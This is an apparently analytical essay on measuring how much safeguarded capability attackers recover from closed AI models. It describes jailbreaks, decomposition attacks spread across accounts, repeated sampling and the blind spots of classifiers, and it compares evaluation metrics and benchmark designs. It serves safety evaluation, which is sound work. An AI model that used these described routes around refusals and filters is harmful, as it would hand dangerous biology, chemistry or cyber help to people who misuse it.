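# Measuring how much refused capability determined users can recover from closed models

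## What closed models refuse and how users get it back

A closed AI model is one that people can use only through its developer's service, either in a chat window or through a programming interface (an API). Users never get a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that produce the model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models this way. Some of what these models can do would be dangerous if misused, especially in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so developers withhold it from ordinary users by training the model to decline certain requests and by adding filters and account checks. These measures are the model's safeguards, and the ability they withhold is its refused capability. Determined users still recover part of it. To measure how much, a tester has to know what the model could do without safeguards and what the same user could do without the model.

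Safeguards can withhold much of a closed model's capability. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos as the version that organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for. OpenAI runs trusted-access programs on a similar principle. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model completed 2.4% of tasks on proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that demonstrate a security flaw) under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders.

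### From request to answer

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer fine-tunes the model on examples of refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it declines similar requests on its own. The model can take the whole conversation into account, but it has no reliable information about who is typing or what the same person asked from another account, and adversarial wording can still get past it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the developers' industry body, leaves open whether such training can be made robust. Robustness can differ widely between models. OpenAI ran a fixed set of attacks on high-risk biology topics with its production filters switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8% of them, and its successor Astra withstood 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had designed the attacks to beat earlier models,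 though half of them came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra.

Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first set cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Astra has several classifiers in sequence. Some read the model's internal activations while it writes an answer. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the output until a second check has judged it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model that decides whether to block it.

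The main thing classifiers miss is intent, because they sort text by its content, and in biology a good project and a bad one can have nearly the same content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone who wants to make a weapon can describe the work as ordinary research. Developers therefore have to choose between blocking some harmless questions and letting some dangerous ones through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology interventions by about 85% but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Tests of the biology safeguards in June were therefore run on a different system from the one users had after the retraining.

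Some safeguards send a question to another model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), questions on some topics went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models adds that the chat apps notify the user of the switch, while the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. After a switch, the user may get a decent answer, but it comes from a model other than the one under test. This is why Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. A tester who treats every non-refusal as a leak would credit Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

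Two further layers act on accounts and over time. Developers keep logs and search them later for abuse that they couldn't detect from a single request. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, in part to detect new jailbreaks and behavior spread across many requests. Some business customers want no retention at all. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that by September the company was introducing enterprise safeguards that it said could give equivalent protection and still let it police misuse. Developers can use logs to connect questions asked days apart, but they can't take back answers the user already has.

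Account enforcement tends to escalate. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on GPT-5, an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. For Astra, OpenAI can also move a suspicious account to a stricter refusal setting. These measures work on one account or organization at a time, but OpenAI assumes in its threat model that a user may combine permissible steps across several accounts and products, or take over the account of someone OpenAI trusts.

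### Three ways of recovering refused help

A harmless example can show how users get around these refusals. Suppose a restaurant instructs its AI assistant never to give out the house recipes.

One way users get refused answers is with a jailbreak. A single-use jailbreak works on one refused request but fails on others, while a universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most of them. Testers define "universal" slightly differently. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that compared four companies' models, required success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), speaking for the UK government's AI Security Institute, instead described a universal jailbreak as one that carries a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. Both definitions reflect the view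 that a single harmful answer matters less than repeated ones. OpenAI takes a similar view in its biology safeguards, and worries less about one answer getting past one layer because it hypothesizes that a real attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting.

Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find on the best-defended models. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. In July 2026, FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks across Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. I don't take this as proof that none exist, and neither does FAR.AI, which held back some attacks and estimates the cost of the search rather than certifying the models. OpenAI's own searches on Astra found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and the company then added mitigations.

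In a decomposition attack, a user splits a refused request into questions that look innocuous, then combines the answers. If a model refused to give a recipe for tomato sauce, for example, the user could ask which vinegar suits tomatoes, how long such a sauce should simmer and how much sugar balances the acid. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker with two models: a strong one that refuses harmful requests, and a weak one that complies with them but can't finish hard tasks. The attacker sends the strong model only the innocuous questions. This helps only with hard tasks, since the weak model can do easy ones unaided. Refusal training and classifiers have little evidence to act on, because each question would be acceptable from anyone. Any evidence of misuse is in the pattern of questions, and a user can spread the questions over several accounts.

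The crudest method is to keep trying. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so an assistant that gives away the recipe in one attempt out of a hundred has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred attempts, if the attempts are independent. A safeguard that rarely fails on a single attempt can therefore still be likely to fail against a persistent attacker. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests by giving the attacker *n* attempts and passing the model only if all *n* fail. Repeated attempts are also easy to notice, so account checks are most likely to catch this method. Users can combine all three methods. People find universal jailbreaks largely by trying a great many candidates, and FAR.AI's comparison took several hundred thousand prompts.

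### When an answer is no help

Even when the assistant doesn't refuse, its answer may not give the user much. A recipe, for example, may have the wrong amount of vinegar, say little more than "use good tomatoes", or be in every cookbook.

Wrong answers are a problem even without safeguards. In Anthropic's chemistry exercises, testers found that Mythos 5 stated derived quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up, and that they could tell which only by doing an independent calculation. A user who can do that calculation needs the model less. Vague answers are harder to count. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tested Astra, classifies responses that do not answer the question in substance as "soft" refusals, and has noted that the remaining answers still vary in risk.

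For these reasons, the attack success rate, the share of dangerous requests that an attack gets a model to comply with, is a better measure of the safeguards than of the attacker's gain. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* counts a task only if the model completes it accurately, and compares the result with what the weak model achieves alone.

### Four scores

Measuring the gain takes four scores on the same set of tasks. Here they are with invented numbers, for a hundred hard questions in a dangerous field:

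| Score | What the tester runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | The guarded model, with plain requests | 5 |
| Model under attack | The guarded model, with a jailbreak, decomposition or repeated attempts | 45 |
| Ceiling | The helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or filters | 80 |
| Attacker's baseline | The same attacker with search, other tools and freely available models, but without the guarded model | 30 |

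Measured against the baseline, the attacker gained fifteen questions' worth of ability, although the first two rows alone suggest forty. The ceiling shows that the attack did not recover another thirty-five. Each of the four values is hard to get right, and how best to combine them into one figure is a separate choice.

The direct score depends on how the tester counts refusals. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra got 38 right (63%), or 54 (90%) if every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer counts as correct. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both corrected scores are guesses at the most the model could score if it withheld nothing. Counting withheld answers as correct assumes that the model knew all of them, while leaving them out assumes that it would have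 done as well on those questions as on the rest.

Testers can use a helpful-only model to measure the ceiling instead of guessing it, though the measurement is imperfect. Anthropic ran many of its weapons-related tests on a helpful-only version from earlier in training. It expected this version's abilities to match the final model's but did not compare the two directly, and it saw some tendency in the helpful-only version to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of tasks. At OpenAI, a helpful-only Astra scored lower than the ordinary Astra on a protein-function test (0.35 against 0.40) and higher on a test of coronavirus cell entry (0.45 against 0.42). The real ceiling cannot be lower than the ordinary model's score, so it makes sense to use the higher of the two scores, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

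The baseline gets the least attention, and measuring it can be expensive because it may require human participants. Anthropic's trial on novel chemical agents had seven PhD chemists working with the model and a small control group of three with only the internet. A baseline also goes out of date, because each stronger model that anyone can download raises what attackers can do without the closed model and makes the same jailbreak less useful to them.

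### Who measures, and with what access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development documents.

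Developers have full access to their own models and run most of the tests. OpenAI's internal attackers could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, as well as the safeguard policies they were trying to bypass. Because developers are evaluating their own products, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that third parties either gather the evidence on safeguards or assess the developer's evidence. The institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix vulnerabilities. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements.

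Outside testers get whatever access the developer chooses to give them. For Astra, SecureBio received helpful-only checkpoints and two guarded configurations, which in principle is enough to measure both the model's maximum capability and how much of it remains with the safeguards in place. Four private companies that searched the same model for jailbreaks had grey-box access, with feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Anthropic gives its external evaluators versions trained to avoid harm, versions without that training, or both.

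Testers without such an arrangement, including most academics, work through the public interface. They can make requests directly, try attacks and, with some effort, establish a baseline, but they rarely have the helpful-only model. Vetted access is only a partial substitute. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the biology researchers in line for Mythos 5 were to get it with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place, and OpenAI's trusted users still meet blocks on the most dangerous requests. Hurel and colleagues write that developers restrict access because they fear theft and leaks, which leaves evaluators without information they need. An outsider can therefore often show that an attack works, but seldom knows how much of the model's ability it recovers.

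## Choosing a measure of recovered capability

The field has no standard measure of recovered capability. Researchers have published half a dozen substitutes, which can give very different results for the same attack. Some measure how many answers got past the safeguards, others measure how many answers were correct, and only a few account for what the attacker could have done anyway.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. It uses the hundred hard questions from the table above, with the same ceiling of 80 correct answers and the same attacker's baseline of 30, but a better attack. The guarded model now complies with 90 of the hundred requests and answers 65 correctly.

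### Counting compliant answers

The attack success rate in this example, compliant answers divided by requests, is 90%. It would still be 90% if every answer were wrong. Studies also define "success" differently. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, note that some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt, and some require that the answer provide what was requested. They give these differences as one reason they could not reproduce some published success rates. Under the strictest definition, the invented attack might score nearer 65% than 90%.

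Usually another AI model judges which answers count, and its mistakes can create differences between systems that aren't there. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the rate that a tester should expect to measure as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates still come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge leans towards "success" on one system's answers and towards "failure" on the other's.

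MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares each system with itself. Testers send a set of harmful prompts plainly, send the same prompts again inside jailbreaks, and grade both sets of answers by the same standard. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

The non-violating rate (NVR) is the share of answers that do not break the safety standard. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric, and MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported that it fell by an average of 19.81 points under attack across 39 text models. For the current version, Maple and colleagues tested eight systems whose weights anyone can download, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The two averages come from different systems, attacks and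 grading rules, so the smaller one isn't evidence that models have become safer.

The current grading does more than count refusals, since it separately rates whether an answer gives actionable help. But an answer can look actionable and be wrong, and the Resilience Gap doesn't account for what the attacker could have found elsewhere. Three of the eight systems had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. They may have recognized the jailbreak's form or failed to understand the altered prompt. A real attacker would have dropped those jailbreaks and asked plainly. In the invented example, if the model had complied with 8 of the hundred plain requests and every compliant answer broke the standard, the gap would be 82 points.

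### Counting correct answers

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, looked at what happens to accuracy once a jailbreak has worked. They mostly took models that answer mathematics and biology questions, made them refuse those subjects, and then jailbroke them. The questions had known answers and the researchers still had the original models, so they could calculate what the jailbreak had cost:

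jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

In the invented example this is (80 − 65) / 80, or 19%. Attacks that got past the refusals about equally often had very different taxes, so a tester can't infer one figure from the other. The tax also doesn't account for what the attacker could do without the model. It would be 19% both for a chemist who could have answered 55 of the questions alone and for a novice who could have answered 5.

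The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability of a model stripped of its safeguards minus that of the same model with them intact. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) calculate effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. They removed the safeguards by retraining models or editing their weights, which only works on models that people can download. For a closed model, the developer's helpful-only version would take the place of the stripped one.

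The invented model's direct score in the earlier table is 5, so its safety gap is 80 − 5, or 75 points. This is how much capability the safeguards withhold from someone who asks plainly, and therefore how much there is to recover. The gap doesn't measure how much an attacker can recover, so it stays at 75 whether the best known jailbreak recovers all of it or none.

### Counting what the attacker gains

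Misuse uplift brings the attacker in. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a later version of the paper on covert adversaries described above, define it for a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes correctly with the strong, guarded model, and r_weak is the share that a weak but compliant model completes alone. The invented attack has an uplift of 65 − 30 = 35 points.

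Uplift doesn't measure what share of the model's capability the attacker recovered. Suppose an attacker's score rises from 30 to 65 on a hundred questions, an uplift of 35 points. That is all the model could add if it would score 65 without safeguards, but only half if it would score 100. Uplift also depends on the choice of baseline, r_weak. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, r_weak is the score of the weak model prompted directly, with no search engine or human expertise. An attacker who has either would start from a higher baseline, and the true uplift would be smaller.

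Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the gain in belief instead of in correct answers. They were studying decomposition attacks, where a success rate based on objectionable answers would miss the harm. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, is the change in the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

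The measure takes the logarithm of the ratio between the attacker's belief in the correct answer after and before questioning the model, and multiplies it by the final belief. A difference in accuracy would be too coarse, because it changes only when the attacker's favourite answer changes. The logarithm alone treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although the second attacker still has almost no idea what the answer is. Multiplying by the final belief gives the first attacker a score of 1.98 and the second 0.02, using natural logarithms.

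Because of the same weighting, the measure penalizes bad information only lightly. An attacker whose belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5 gains 0.80, while one who is misled from 0.5 down to 0.1 loses only 0.16. If both happen to the same attacker on two different questions, the total score is positive even though the attacker's average confidence in the right answers is unchanged. Glukhov and colleagues used small language models as attackers and multiple-choice questions as forbidden knowledge, so they could read off the probability of each option, which is impossible with a human attacker. Like uplift, the measure also has no ceiling.

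### The recovered share

To find out how much of the refused capability an attack recovers, a tester needs the ceiling and the attacker's baseline in one formula:

recovered share = (score under attack − attacker's baseline) / (ceiling − attacker's baseline)

We constructed this ratio from published parts. It is not an established metric, and none of the studies above reports it. The numerator is Brown and colleagues' misuse uplift. The denominator is the uplift that the same attacker would have had from a model with no safeguards, which is the ceiling that Nikolić and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues compare against. A share of 0% means the attack gave the attacker nothing new, and 100% means the safeguards withheld nothing from this attacker.

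The invented attack recovers (65 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 70%. The weaker attack in the earlier table, with 45 correct answers, recovered 30%. Now suppose that a better free model appears and raises the attacker's baseline to 55, while everything else stays the same. The share falls to (65 − 55) / (80 − 55), or 40%. Most of the published measures would not move:

| Measure | Baseline of 30 | Baseline of 55 |
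|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Resilience Gap | 82 points | 82 points |
| Safety gap | 75 points | 75 points |
| Jailbreak tax | 19% | 19% |
| Misuse uplift | 35 points | 10 points |
| Recovered share | 70% | 40% |

Leakage is missing from the table because it needs the attacker's beliefs about each question, which the example doesn't specify.

Published papers use "baseline" to mean different things, so anyone calculating the share from them has to check which meaning applies. Maple and colleagues use it for the guarded model asked plainly. Nikolić and colleagues use it for the model without its refusals, which is the ceiling. Brown and colleagues, and Glukhov and colleagues, use it for what the attacker can do without the strong model.

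The share and the tax are closely related. If the tester calculates the tax over all the tasks, then

recovered share = 1 − tax × ceiling / (ceiling − baseline)

The multiplier on the tax is 80 / 50, or 1.6, with a baseline of 30, and 3.2 with a baseline of 55. The jailbreak loses the attacker the same fifteen answers at either baseline, but these are 30% of the possible gain at the lower one and 60% at the higher one. A tax of 63% would wipe out the whole gain at the lower baseline, while 31% would be enough at the higher one. So the same tax matters more as free models improve.

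A falling share means that the closed model is contributing less, but the attacker can be just as dangerous as before. With the higher baseline, the attacker still answers 65 questions with the closed model and now answers 55 without it. The share is useful for judging the closed model and its safeguards. Judging how dangerous the attacker is requires the raw scores, so testers should publish them next to the share.

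### When ceiling and baseline nearly meet

The ratio becomes unstable when the closed model is barely better than what the attacker already has. Suppose that on a hundred questions the ceiling is 60 and the baseline is 55. An attack that scores 58 has recovered 60%. Three fewer correct answers would lower that to 0% and three more would raise it to 120%, and a difference of three could easily arise by chance.

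The uncertainty is already large before that point. If the three scores came from independent samples of a hundred questions each, the 95% interval around the 70% in the main example would run from about 48% to 92%. With the baseline at 55, the interval around 40% would run from slightly below zero to about 86%. Running all three conditions on the same questions normally narrows these ranges, because hard questions are hard in every condition, but a share estimated from a hundred questions is still rough.

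Errors in the ceiling cause a similar problem. OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored lower than the ordinary model on one biology test. A ceiling that is too low inflates the share recovered, sometimes past 100%, especially when the gap between ceiling and baseline is small. In that case, it is better to report the uplift in points, with its margin of error, and leave out the ratio. A small gap is also a useful finding, since it means that even a complete bypass would add little on these tasks.

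The other remedy is to choose tasks that keep the baseline and the ceiling far apart. Brown and colleagues require tasks that the weak model can't do, that the guarded model refuses and that a helpful-only model can answer. This puts the baseline near random guessing and the ceiling near the maximum score, where the ratio is stable. However, the resulting share holds only for tasks of that kind, and an attacker's real project also contains many steps that a free model can handle.

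### Average attack or best attack

A tester who has tried twenty jailbreaks can report their average score or the best one. The best score is usually the right choice for estimating what determined users recover, because they don't pick jailbreaks at random. The two scores can differ widely. Brown and colleagues tried six attacks on GPT-5. A simple adaptive jailbreak completed 1.3% of the tasks, no more than asking directly, and the best decomposition attack completed 50.6%. The average was about 24%, and adding more attacks that don't work would have lowered it further.

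The best attack also differs from model to model. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same adaptive jailbreak was the strongest of the six attacks, at 67.3%. A tester who used only that jailbreak would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost impossible to break and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was very easy to break. Using only the best decomposition attack, the tester would have measured 51% on GPT-5 and 66% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

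Small differences in the tax can matter here as well. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost an average of 7.7% of its accuracy across 28 jailbreaks and 2% under the strongest automated attack. In the invented example with the baseline at 55, these losses give recovered shares of 75% and 94%, assuming that every request gets through.

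If a tester tries several attacks on the same questions and reports the best score, luck will tend to inflate that score, and more so the more attacks they try. Testers usually avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of questions and scoring it on another. Maple and colleagues configured their attacks on about fifteen development prompts, which they kept out of the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues had a related problem, because they tried ten phrasings of each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. They did the same for the model without a jailbreak, so that both got the same benefit.

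An average can still show whether a new safeguard helps against a broad range of known attacks, and it approximates what someone gets by copying a jailbreak from a forum without knowing which ones work. The best result also depends on how long the tester searched. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the cost of that search in dollars, which none of the measures above include.

### One try or many

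If a request succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova and colleagues show that comparing success rates can mislead when attacks get different numbers of tries. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on the same model. For the first attack, the researchers drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one. For the second, they drew one answer. A request with a 1% chance of working per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat requests with no jailbreak, fifty times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, which used a slightly different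 judge, the best of seventeen published jailbreaks reached about 88% on that model.

A tester can't use the average success rate on single tries to predict how many requests will succeed after repeated tries. If twenty of a hundred requests always succeed and the other eighty never do, the success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after fifty. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the rate after one try is the same, but after fifty tries nearly all the requests have succeeded. A tester who wants to know about persistent attackers has to record the result of every try on every request.

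To recover a capability, an attacker has to know which of the model's answers to believe, so compliance in one of fifty tries is not enough. Checking answers may be easy in cybersecurity, where someone can run an exploit and see whether it works, but in biology a check may take weeks in a laboratory. Counting a task as solved when any of K answers is correct assumes that the attacker can check answers perfectly and without effort. On multiple-choice questions, this measure rewards guessing, because ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time. Where the attacker cannot check answers this way, the tester should score the one answer that the attacker settles on.

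The number of tries has to be the same on both sides of the subtraction. If the attacker gets fifty tries with the guarded model, the baseline should also allow fifty tries with the free one. Otherwise the uplift includes the benefit of extra tries, which the attacker could also have had with the free model.

### Mean score or hardest step

A mean over tasks is a suitable measure when the attacker benefits from every correct answer, but many dangerous projects fail if a single step is missing. Suppose the hundred invented questions cover five stages of a project, with twenty questions each. Under attack, the model might score 90%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 0% on the stages. The mean is 65%, as before, but the attacker cannot finish the project without getting help with the last stage elsewhere.

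If an attacker has a 65% chance of success at each of five stages, gets one try at each, and the chances are independent, the probability of completing all five is 0.65^5, or about 12%. The corresponding ceiling is 33% and the baseline 0.2%. The recovered share of whole projects is then 35%, half of the 70% for single questions. These assumptions are harsh, since real attackers can retry a failed stage, and a conversation with the model may help them find the fault. But in general, when a jailbreak makes a model somewhat less accurate, the losses multiply along a chain of steps. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks lowered a model's score by 40% on multi-step research tasks, compared with 8–15% on single questions.

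Maple and colleagues describe a security benchmark for AI agents that distinguishes intermediate success, where an attack diverts an agent from its user's goal, from end-to-end success, where the attacker gets the intended outcome. Researchers measuring recovered capability can likewise report the share recovered at each stage, highlighting the lowest, as well as the mean. The stage with the lowest share matters most if the attacker has no other way to complete it. If a supplier or a hired expert could complete it, that help belongs in the attacker's baseline.

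### All requests or only those that got through

The guarded model blocked ten of the hundred invented requests, and the calculations so far count those ten as failures. Nikolić and colleagues exclude such requests and measure accuracy only on the answers that got past the refusal, to separate the quality of the answers from the strength of the attack. By that rule, the model's jailbroken accuracy is 65 out of 90, or 72%, and the tax is 10% instead of 19%. Using 72% in the recovered share would raise it from 70% to 84%.

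Scoring only answered requests is better for studying how a jailbreak affects a model's thinking. An estimate of what an attacker recovers should count all requests, since a blocked request recovers nothing. If a paper states which measure it used, readers can convert accuracy on answered requests to accuracy on all requests by multiplying it by the success rate, here 0.90 × 72% = 65%. Multiplying the 65% by 90% again would subtract the blocked requests twice.

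Counting a blocked request as a failure slightly understates what the attacker can do, because they still have the free tools. If those tools solve three of the ten blocked questions, in line with the baseline of 30, the attacker ends with 68 correct answers and a share of 76%. The cleanest test gives the attacker every other tool in both conditions and the guarded model in only one.

### Evasion and accuracy from the same attack

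Testers often measure separately how frequently an attack evades the safeguards and how much accuracy the model keeps under it. The two numbers can be meaningfully multiplied only if they belong to the same attack. Suppose one jailbreak gets 95% of requests through but leaves the model with half its accuracy, and another gets 5% through and leaves it with 98%. The first delivers about 48% of the model's normal performance and the second about 5%. Multiplying the best evasion rate by the best accuracy gives 93%, which neither attack achieves.

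Zhu and colleagues show that real attacks spread out in this way. They plotted classifier evasion and accuracy loss for each jailbreak on three Claude models that have classifiers. Some complicated ciphers evaded the classifiers in 52–92% of cases but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got through, regardless of how much they reduced accuracy. One automated attack evaded the classifiers in 92–100% of cases with an accuracy loss below 5%. Their 7.7% average therefore mostly reflects attacks that would have failed against the deployed system. The automated attack is the relevant one for measuring a recovered share.

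Ideally, a study should also measure evasion and accuracy on the same questions. Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on 25 harmful biology prompts and accuracy on harmless science questions, and they say they assume the loss of accuracy carries over to the harmful prompts. Dombrowski and colleagues also use two sets of questions, and call the product of compliance and accuracy a proxy that may overestimate the danger. The error can be large. If a model complies with half of the dangerous requests and can answer half of them correctly, the product is 25%. The true share answered correctly could be anywhere from zero, if the model complies only with requests it can't answer correctly, to 50%, if it complies only with those it can.

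### When a weaker model answers

When a service passes blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's did with Fable 5, some correct answers may come from a model that the attacker could have asked directly. The attacker's baseline should therefore include the questions that the weaker model answers when asked plainly. If it answers 50 in the invented example, the baseline rises from 30 to 50 and the recovered share falls from 70% to (65 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 50%.

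The tester has to record which model wrote each answer and credit the stronger, guarded model only with its own. The higher baseline, which includes the weaker model's help, is right for judging how well the stronger model's safeguards hold. A developer deciding whether to keep both models available also needs a baseline that includes neither model, because the developer would be supplying the weaker model's help too.

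## Choosing test tasks and grading the answers

To calculate a recovered share, a tester needs tasks that the guarded model refuses and that have answers someone can mark right or wrong. Few tasks meet both conditions. Ordinary science questions have known answers, but the model already answers them without an attack, so there is no refused capability to recover. It refuses to help with weapons, but marking an answer about them takes a specialist and sometimes a laboratory, and publishing the answer key would be dangerous.

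Brown and colleagues found both problems in existing tests. WMDP is a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to weapons work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have strong refusal training, yet they answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing. HarmBench is a standard set of openly harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. With a simple jailbreak, even relatively weak models mostly scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, so an attacker hardly needs a strong model for them.

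### Harmless questions as stand-ins

Testers can instead measure accuracy on harmless questions and assume that the result carries over to harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues did this with five multiple-choice question sets, on subjects including graduate-level science, virology troubleshooting and DNA cloning. Models don't refuse these questions, so testers can measure a model's full accuracy by asking the questions directly. They don't need a helpful-only version of the model, and anyone can check the grading.

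The assumption could fail, because a jailbroken model may still hedge or leave things out when a question is dangerous, and harmless questions would never reveal that. The result also depends on which stand-in the tester chooses. Averaged over all the models in the study, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the graduate-level science set and 12.0% on WMDP biology. The science set requires more reasoning. Letting the models think before answering raised their scores by about 25 points on the science set and by 1 point on WMDP. A tester who had only the WMDP results would probably underestimate how much a jailbreak reduces performance on tasks that need planning or calculation.

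Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions. In one version, they gave the model a standing instruction not to answer questions on a subject. In another, they fine-tuned it on examples of refusals. Either method made Llama 3.1 70B refuse more than 95% of grade-school mathematics problems, but the instruction alone was less reliable on the 8B and 405B models (69.5% and 78.3%). For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusal training. They used another model to rewrite the mathematics problems to be about bombs and similar subjects, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. The rewriting might have garbled some problems, so they also rewrote each one with unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept the problem only if Claude could solve the harmless version.

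This design is good at isolating how much the jailbreak degrades the model's answers, but a free model can solve most grade-school math problems, so the attacker's baseline is too close to the ceiling for the recovered share to be useful. Refusals that researchers add in a single round of training may also be easier to bypass than a developer's own, and a biology classifier probably wouldn't block an arithmetic problem about bombs.

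### Filtering for questions that are hard and refused

Brown and colleagues wrote new questions and filtered them. Their pipeline is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, after defenses that keep track of a user's earlier requests. It applies the three criteria mentioned earlier (too hard for weak models, refused by guarded ones, answerable by helpful-only ones) in reverse order:

| Step | Rule | Questions left |
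|---|---|---|
| Write | GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions to be more dangerous, on the same topics | 4,800 |
| Answerable | DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all choose the same answer | 4,042 |
| Refused | Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 |
| Hard | Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, two weaker models, are wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

About 1% of the candidate questions were kept. An appendix to the paper gives a higher number of candidates, in three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. These rounds left 57 questions, and the researchers dropped the seven most similar. After the first round, they also listed ten harmful topics that the remaining questions didn't cover and had GPT-4.1 write questions on them. The resulting set covers only biology, but the same method produced another 15 questions on cybersecurity. Difficult mathematics and standard jailbreak requests yielded no usable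 questions.

The filtered questions seem to measure ability in biology. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a combined measure of performance on biology tests. The correlation was 0.11 for scores on WMDP biology.

The answer key is less reliable because it is whatever the three strong models agreed on. They may share mistakes, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions. The difficulty filter then raises the share of wrong keys, because a weak model that answers a wrongly keyed question correctly is counted as failing it. If 1% of the 1,227 refused questions (about twelve) had a wrong key, and the weak models disagreed with the key on half of those, six of the final fifty keys would be wrong. Requiring agreement also removes questions on which the strong models disagree, which probably include the hardest ones, where a closed model might add the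 most.

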